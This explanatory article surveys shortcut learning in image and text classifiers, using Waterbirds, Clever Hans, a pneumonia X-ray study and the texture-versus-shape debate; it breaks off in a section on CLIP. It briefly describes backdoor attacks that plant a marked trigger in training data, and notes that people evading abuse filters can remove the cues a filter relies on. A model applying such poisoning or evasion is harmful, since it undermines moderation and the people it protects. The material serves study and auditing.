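# Shortcut Learning in Text and Image Classifiers, and How Adversaries Exploit It

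## What is a shortcut in machine learning?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives right answers on a model's training data, and on similar data, for reasons that have little to do with the task. A model that has to tell cows from camels may go by the colour of the ground, because cows in photographs mostly stand on grass and camels mostly stand on sand. Such a model scores well on typical photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers have found the same fault in systems that read chest X-rays and in systems that screen social media posts for abuse. Shortcuts in abuse filters also help people who want to post harmful material, because they can evade a filter that responds to how the material looks rather than what it means.

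A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a post or a picture, one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on a collection of correctly labelled inputs, called a training set, rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise its average error on that set.

A classifier usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold above which the system treats that score as a yes. Suppose a moderation classifier gives each post a hate speech score between 0 and 1, and the platform removes everything above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 can increase both recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags) and the number of false positives (harmless items that it flags). Raising the threshold can increase the number of false negatives (harmful items that it passes).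 Moving the threshold doesn't change what the score is based on, so a classifier that scores posts by a keyword still does so at every threshold.

Developers normally test a classifier by splitting their labelled data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test data then come from the same source, and were collected in the same way, as the training data, so this is called an in-distribution or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test. A shifted or "out-of-distribution" test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures of cows taken only on beaches.

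### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example of a shortcut. The researchers trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the arrangement so that position no longer matched the label, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because the network had learned to use the position of the objects rather than their shape.

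At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three pass any in-distribution test, so telling them apart requires a shifted test. The pixel-counting rule fails when objects have random sizes, and the position rule fails when objects appear in new places.

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four nested sets, each inside the one before:

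- All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training set, since every picture has white pixels.
- Rules that solve the training set. Some of these fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is overfitting.
- Rules that also solve an in-distribution test. Shortcuts sit here, next to the rule that the developers wanted.
- The intended rule, here classification by shape, which also holds up on shifted tests.

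The training pictures did not favour shape over position, so they gave the network no way to distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. A shortcut therefore depends on both the data and the model, and a dataset that misleads one architecture may not mislead another.

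### A correlation in the data, a shortcut in the model

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The irrelevant feature is often a surface cue in the input's form or setting, such as a word, a file format or a background, that does not itself make the label right.

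A classifier has a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes the correlation from the reliance in its notation. An attribute *a* is correlated with a label *y* in the training data when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that the presence of the attribute changes the probability of the label. The trained classifier may rely on only some of these attributes. An auditor can therefore find candidate cues by searching the data, but only experiments on the classifier can show which ones it uses.

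Spurious correlations come either from the world itself or from how the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a perfectly random sample of birds would show that correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a dataset with the second kind, in which a photographer's signature appears on the pictures of waterbirds but on none of the landbirds. The signature has no link to waterbirds outside that dataset, so better sampling would remove the correlation.

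Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the classifier's task, even when the pixels and correlations are the same. In a photo of a bird, the background is a distraction if the task is to identify the bird, but it is the evidence if the task is to sort photos by habitat, in which case the bird may mislead the classifier.

### The dispute over "spurious"

Researchers disagree about the word "shortcut" partly because of this dependence on purpose. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and contrasts a view based on generalisation with one based on cause and effect.

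In the standard statistical definition, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show that this definition poorly fits what machine-learning researchers worry about. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do quite well.

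Bell and Wang then reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded why each one treats a correlation as bad. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. In 126 papers (44%), the objection was that the correlation fails to hold on new data; in 104 (36%), that it is irrelevant to the task; in 80 (28%), that it does harm; and in 53 (18%), that a human would not use it. Many papers fall into more than one category, and classifying them required judgement, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that few papers used a causal definition.

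The most popular criterion for a shortcut is that it fails on new data. This means little unless the new data is specified, because every rule fails on some conceivable dataset. Bell and Wang find that authors rarely specify it.

Stricter definitions can fail even on simple cases. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, and links this to attributes that appear under more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can also be perfect, and that its strength should not decide whether it counts as spurious. The stars and moons example supports this, since position matched the label in every training picture.

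*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcuts differently, by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. Once the model is in use, the spurious part carries none. This definition is precise and suits tasks where the core features are noisy. Read literally, though, it leaves out the stars and moons example too, because the network relied on position even though shape alone determines the label and position adds no information.

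Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a label and a single feature of a text, such as a word, is spurious, because the meaning of language depends on how words combine. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines this claim with a toy grammar and a causal model. It finds that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature can affect the label without correlating with it. In film reviews, for example, "not" reverses both "good" and "bad", so across many reviews it might not correlate with either a positive or a negative label. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so identifying the correlations that threaten a classifier's reliability requires knowledge of the subject.

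The definition by relevance is probably the most useful of these for people who build or audit classifiers, even though it is vague. To apply it, they have to write down what the classifier is supposed to respond to, and they need that description to check whether a cue is a shortcut.

### Clever Hans

Researchers in the field also use different terms. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that were developed under different names, including the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse), shortcut learning and simplicity bias.

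Hans was a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with number cards and reported in *Clever Hans* that 98% of the horse's answers were right when the questioner knew the number, but 8% were right when nobody present did. Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements of the questioner's head.

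Pfungst's trials with hidden cards were in effect a shifted test, because he kept the horse and the task the same but removed the cue. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that a century after Hans, studies of animal cognition still pass peer review without proper controls of this kind.

### What an average hides

A dataset could contain 1,000 pictures of birds. Of 500 waterbirds, 475 appear on water and 25 on land. Of 500 landbirds, 475 appear on land and 25 on water. A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever it detects water.

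| Bird and background | Pictures | Label from background alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | Waterbird | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | Landbird | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | Landbird | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | Waterbird | 0% |

The classifier gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst, is zero. An in-distribution test has the same mix of pictures, so the classifier scores 95% there too. On a shifted test with 250 pictures in each row, it scores 50%, no better than chance, and if the original proportions were reversed, it would score 5%.

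Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a real dataset with this 95-to-5 split. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of either water (lakes and oceans) or land (forests). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, they divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups had enough pictures. They then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to calculate the average accuracy.

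A standard image network, trained until it fitted the training images perfectly, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. After a single pass through the training data, the same kind of network reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the zero that a pure background rule would score there. On average accuracy alone, both look like decent classifiers, 3.5 points apart. The fully trained network had evidently learned a good deal about birds, but it still got two in five of the worst-group pictures wrong. Real models often use a mix of the intended features and the cue.

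Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because someone must first think of the cue and label the test pictures for it. Sagawa and colleagues could do this because they had added the backgrounds themselves.

### Overfitting and adversarial examples

Relying on a shortcut is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, in the extreme case by memorising them, so it does badly on held-out examples from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those examples, because the cue it uses is as common in them as in the training data.

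A model can both rely on a shortcut and memorise training examples. The fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but failed on many similar test images. It plausibly used the background where that worked and memorised the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a known tendency of very large models. On the separate question of why training favours the shortcut cue, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one small network that a maximally strong cue ends up dominating the intended feature.

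An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered with small, optimised changes, often too slight for a person to see, so that the model misclassifies it. A shortcut, by contrast, is a rule inside the model, and it can fail without any attacker, for example when a gull appears in a field. The invisible changes in an adversarial image act on patterns that do predict the label in the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

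Attackers can also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, they add examples that carry a small mark and a label of their choice, and the trained model then gives that label to anything with the mark. Under the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the link between the mark and the label is a spurious correlation that the attacker created deliberately through sampling. The survey suggests that methods for finding backdoors may also help find accidental shortcuts.

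## Why do models learn surface cues when meaning would serve better?

Training minimises a classifier's average error, which depends only on whether its outputs match the labels. A photo of a waterbird is labelled "waterbird", with no indication of which pixels justify the label. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, a task stated this way doesn't stop a model from using the background. Using any feature that separates the labels lowers the error, even if the feature has nothing to do with birds.

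### The best rule can be the shortcut

Suppose half the posts in a training set are harmful and a classifier can detect two features in each post. One is a surface cue, such as a keyword, which appears in 95% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. The other is a content feature, a rough reading of the post's meaning, which agrees with the label 85% of the time. The two are independent given the label, so the content feature is equally likely to be wrong about a post whether the cue is right or wrong.

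The most accurate way to combine independent evidence is to add log-odds. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which is added when the feature indicates "harmful" and subtracted when it indicates "harmless". The cue's weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the content feature's is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

| Cue points to | Content points to | Total log-odds | Probability of harm | Share of posts |
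|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | +4.68 | 99% | 40.75% |
| Harmful | Harmless | +1.21 | 77% | 9.25% |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1.21 | 23% | 9.25% |
| Harmless | Harmless | −4.68 | 1% | 40.75% |

With a decision threshold of 50%, the classifier follows the cue whenever the cue and the content feature disagree. The content feature changes the classifier's confidence but never its decision, so accuracy is 95%, the same as for a classifier that ignores meaning. If the cue later becomes uninformative, accuracy drops to 50%, although the content feature alone would still give 85%. If people trying to evade a filter remove the cue from every harmful post, recall drops to zero. Lowering the threshold to 20% would then catch 85% of the harmful posts, but false positives would rise from 5% to about 19% of harmless posts.

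Training succeeded here, because no rule based on these two features does better on the training data than the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regularised linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce the loss on new data from the same source.

If the network had a second content feature, independent of the first and equally good, the two would have a combined weight of 3.47, enough to outweigh the cue when they agree. But the network has to extract those features from raw text or pixels before it can weigh them, and it may learn to rely on a cue first.

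### Cues that win despite predicting less

A network may rely more on one cue than on others that predict the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Every picture with label 1 might be a small red square, and every picture with label 2 a medium blue ellipse. The researchers then showed the trained network pictures that combined cues from different labels, such as a small blue triangle, and used its predictions to infer which cue it relied on.

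The researchers ran the test on a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random starting points. All three relied almost entirely on colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored at chance, one in three, on every other cue, while the convolutional network also learned to use size and shape to some extent. On photographs of faces, the networks generally relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. These three cues didn't fully explain the networks' accuracy on the faces, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. When the researchers left out the cue the networks relied on most, the networks used the next one instead.

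Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a function's shortest description. Far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, but their estimates for each cue correlated well with the networks' preferences.

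Experiments with equally predictive cues don't show whether a model can favor a simple cue over a more predictive one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that predicted it no better. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its values by a constant, so that it accounted for more of the input's variation.

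Hermann and colleagues found that when both features predicted equally well, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even though it predicted less well. Adding layers strengthened this preference. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a standard image network favoured the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even if the square predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be part of the reason networks rely on them. On bird photographs, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting. Keywords are presumably also highly available to text classifiers, but the experiments used only vectors and images.

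They also derive the effect mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If that layer uses the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's scale and μ is a number that grows with its predictivity. For features that predict 90% and 85% of labels, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger. The derivation rests on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. In the experiments on depth, the researchers scaled the shortcut up by a factor of 64. They also prove that the bias is zero for a network with no non-linear function.

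### How an early cue blocks a later one

In one account, called gradient starvation, a model that can already classify a post confidently from a keyword learns little more from that post about what it means. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that stays positive even for correct answers and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in them. For two labels, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−m), where the margin *m* is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. Each training step adjusts the parameters in proportion to the slope of this curve. The slope has size 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so an example at the higher margin contributes about 28 times less to further learning.

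The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a class where one feature appears in every example and another in only some of them. The common feature slows the learning of the rare one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a similar effect with two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the clouds were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods and a different optimiser did not change that.

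*Gradient Starvation* also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce the trained network's response to another. The proof assumes a very wide network, two labels and two slightly overlapping features. Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that would only cause overfitting.

### Memorising the exceptions

A model with enough parameters can memorise the training examples that contradict a cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that this makes large models more likely to rely on the shortcut, because training tends towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In the two-feature example, a model that followed the cue would have to memorise 50 exceptions in every 1,000 posts, compared with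 150 for a model that followed the content feature.

One study varied model size on two image tasks. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blond hair from other colours, with blond men being rare. Rare groups were given extra weight in training so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, while networks large enough to fit every training picture got more than 60% wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group error rose from 26.6% at the best small size to at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Average error, however, fell with size on both tasks.

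This effect depended on the extra weighting and on the data, so it doesn't show that larger models rely more on shortcuts in general. Without the extra weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so small models had no advantage. In a synthetic version, larger models did better on the worst group when the cue was equally common with both labels. Larger models also did better on the worst group in both image tasks when the researchers discarded pictures from the larger groups until all groups were the same size.

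### Where the explanations conflict

These accounts overlap but disagree on why models prefer one cue to another. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the cue's simplicity, and they take the similar cue rankings across three architectures as evidence that architecture matters little. Hermann and colleagues find that architecture matters a good deal, since the bias grows with depth and disappears in linear models. Both findings can be true, because Scimeca and colleagues tested only deep, non-linear architectures.

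The conflict over linear models is sharper. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove that a linear classifier can misclassify at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on, provided that examples that contradict the cue are rare, the cue is much less noisy than the core feature, and the model has enough spare inputs to memorise with. In their setting, the cue and the core feature are equally easy to extract, so the model can't be relying on the cue because it is simpler.

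Part of the difference comes from how bias is measured. Hermann and colleagues count reliance on a shortcut as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the statistically best classifier's reliance. By that measure, the classifier in the two-feature example has no bias, even though it follows the cue in every decision. An auditor who wants to know whether a filter will fail when the keyword disappears needs to measure total reliance rather than the excess.

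There is also no accepted measure of simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several from earlier work, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easily a feature can be read out of an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to correlate in practice. Availability is also hard to interpret when researchers measure it in a trained network instead of building it into the data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label, so a high value could reflect an easy cue, a predictive one or both.

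The simplest explanation for a shortcut in a real dataset is that the cue predicts the label better than any other feature the model can extract. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation are needed only to explain cases where a model passes over a more predictive feature, and showing that this happened requires an estimate of how well that feature would have predicted the label.

### Should a single word ever decide the label?

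Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view of language in *Competency Problems*. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after "far from", so the word alone should carry no information about whether a review is positive. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels, each would then have a 50% probability given any one word. Real reviews do not meet this condition, which Gardner and colleagues attribute to how people write reviews rather than to what "amazing" contributes to meaning.

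They model the difference as biased collection. A collector draws reviews from an ideal, balanced source. If a negative review contains "amazing", the collector discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the collected reviews that contain the word, the share of positive ones is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is 52.6% when *r* = 0.1 and 90.9% when *r* = 0.9.

That formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the correlation just as large but makes it easier to detect. A share of 52.6% is indistinguishable from chance if the word occurs 100 times, but more than five standard errors away from 50% if it occurs 10,000 times. Models pick up such slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The probability the model assigned to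 a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a statistically strong link to that label than for words with a weak link.

If we accept the argument, both features in the two-feature example would be spurious, including the one that reflects meaning, because each predicts the label by itself. Eisenstein illustrates the problem with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, and the competency criterion treats them alike. Yet replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation between "pizza" and praise could vanish in another group of reviewers, but the one between "amazing" and praise would vanish only if the word's meaning or typical use changed.

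A model also doesn't need to ignore every word that correlates with a label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, since changing it should not affect the label. The word "not" is often necessary, because nobody can tell whether "the differential will ___ grow" contradicts an earlier sentence without knowing what fills the gap. In their experiments, removing such necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

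The competency argument works best as a standard for tests. If no single word in a test set predicts the answer, a keyword rule will score at chance, so the test shows whether a model can combine words. The standard is too strict for a working filter, and Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that using the word "amazing" as a cue helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

### More data and larger models

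More data helps in one situation, when the better feature is present but hard to learn. Paren tested this with strings of bits in which the label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made a feature harder to learn, and random errors made it less predictive. In one experiment with two such features, a transformer and a simpler multilayer network both learned to use the more predictive one once they had at least 80,000 training examples.

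Paren also tested more distractions, combining five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one harder feature that was always right. Given 8,000 examples, both networks usually struggled to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten or more bits. An unlimited supply of fresh examples improved the multilayer network throughout, but the transformer often got worse. Part of the transformer's trouble was too little training. On a single 18-bit feature with no distractions, it reached 76% accuracy from 8,000 examples but only 50% from 80,000 with the same number of training steps. When the steps grew with the dataset, it reached 100% from 80,000. The comparison provides little evidence about large language models because the networks were small, the data were artificial, and the two networks differed in size and training settings as well as design.

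Work on larger networks doesn't show the problem disappearing either. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) propose generative training as a remedy in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. For comparison, they trained ordinary image classifiers of 50 to 152 layers from scratch. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 88.8% accuracy on in-distribution data and 32.2% on the worst group. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, an ordinary text classifier scored 90.6% and 53.3% on the same two measures.

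Larger language models have done better on some shifted tests. Joshi and colleagues compared two pretrained models, BERT-base and the larger RoBERTa-large, on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. On HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap, accuracy on such pairs was 12.9% for BERT-base and 56.2% for RoBERTa-large. On similar pairs from the ordinary test data, it was 82.5% and 93.6%. The models also differed in their pretraining, so size may not explain all of the improvement. Nor may reliance on overlap explain all of the gap between the two tests, because HANS contains grammatical constructions that were rare in training and may have caused some of the errors.

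The kind of data a developer adds matters more than the amount. In the two-feature example, a million more posts from the same source would leave the weights at 2.94 and 1.73. Suppose the developer instead adds posts in which the keyword is equally common among harmful and harmless ones, while the content feature stays as reliable as before. Once these posts make up more than about 22% of the training set, the keyword matches the label less than 85% of the time overall, and the model starts to follow the content feature when the two features conflict.

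## Which surface cues do image classifiers rely on?

### Backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates how unusual backgrounds can mislead image classifiers, using three photographs of cows labelled by a commercial service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top five labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, they included "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the sea, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

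Three photographs prove little, so Beery and colleagues ran a larger test with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture whenever they detect heat or movement. A camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The researchers trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine others in the same region.

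The network misclassified 19.1% of the animals at the locations it had trained on and 41.0% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping halved the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the old ones. Background may explain some of the remaining gap, because a rectangular crop leaves some ground around the animal. But lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, so the test can't show how much of the gap came from the background.

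Waterbirds gives a cleaner measurement because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds themselves. A network trained with a strong penalty on large weights scored 95.7% on average but 21.3% on its worst group. The fully trained network scored 60.0% on its worst group, and the briefly trained one scored 6.7%. They found a similar gap in the CelebA hair-colour task, where the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, and a fully trained network scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

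Waterbirds has faults, including some wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a corrected version and on one with a different mix of species in the rare group. With the new mix, most existing training methods lost worst-group accuracy, and one that had scored very well on the original dropped by about 34.7%. A good score on Waterbirds may depend partly on which birds are in the rare group.

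### The hospital in the X-ray

The evidence that a chest X-ray model learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease is a little less direct than people often suggest. It comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018).

The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. The researchers trained a neural network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

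| Test X-rays | AUC of the network | AUC from knowing only the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| NIH only | 0.733 | 0.5 |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 0.5 |

Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled X-rays, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Knowing the hospital doesn't help within a single hospital, and there the network trained on the pooled X-rays had an AUC much lower than its pooled 0.931. It did about as well as networks trained on one hospital alone (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH). A developer who looked only at the pooled result would have thought that combining the data had produced a much better pneumonia detector.

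A separate network, trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One influential feature was the marker labelling the patient's left or right side. These results show that the X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used that information.

To test whether a network trained to detect pneumonia used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better than one trained on an even split on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the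 network used the hospital, or something closely tied to it, as a cue. The Indiana results are imprecise, however, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

### Texture or shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape, as many researchers had assumed. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make test pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

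When pictures combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, the networks tested mostly went by texture, while people mostly went by shape. For example, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. This preference was not a fixed property of the architecture, because the same architecture learned to go by shape when trained on a repainted version of ImageNet.

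Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of this experiment on three main grounds:

- The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as contours, so a network that chose the texture label may have been responding to those.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
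- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that testing a model on pictures with conflicting cues shows which cue it relies on more, but not how much it relies on either in an ordinary picture. They therefore suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape, the overall outline, by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, the form of an object's parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour.

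Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of written names instead of icons. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
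| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the second point because both use the same architecture. But the researchers note that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling, so the improvement may come partly from training on similar pictures.

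The first conclusion is less secure, because the researchers did not suppress texture and shape equally. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Accuracy would probably have dropped further if the filter had removed more texture. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. The researchers chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the results may not apply to harder pictures.

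The networks may still rely on texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost about 2%.

The two experiments can also give different results when both are correct. In the earlier example, a classifier combines a keyword with a reading of the content. If an auditor could blank out the keyword so that it counted for neither label, accuracy would fall only from 95% to 85%, which is 89% of the original. But the classifier chooses the keyword's label whenever the keyword and the content conflict. A suppression test underestimates a cue's influence when other features can replace it, and a conflict test can't show how often the cue matters in ordinary pictures.

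For someone auditing a filter, the conflict test more closely resembles an adversary adding a misleading cue, while the suppression test more closely resembles a cue going missing. The difference between local and global shape also matters for hateful images hidden in harmless scenes, where the details and the overall outline show different things.

Reliance on these features also varies with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images and found that the networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a field seen from above is largely a texture, and the colour of a tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis.

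### Models trained on images with text

Many newer systems learn from pictures paired with text. The best known, CLIP, learns to match pictures with their captions. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short description for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the picture. It needs no further training.

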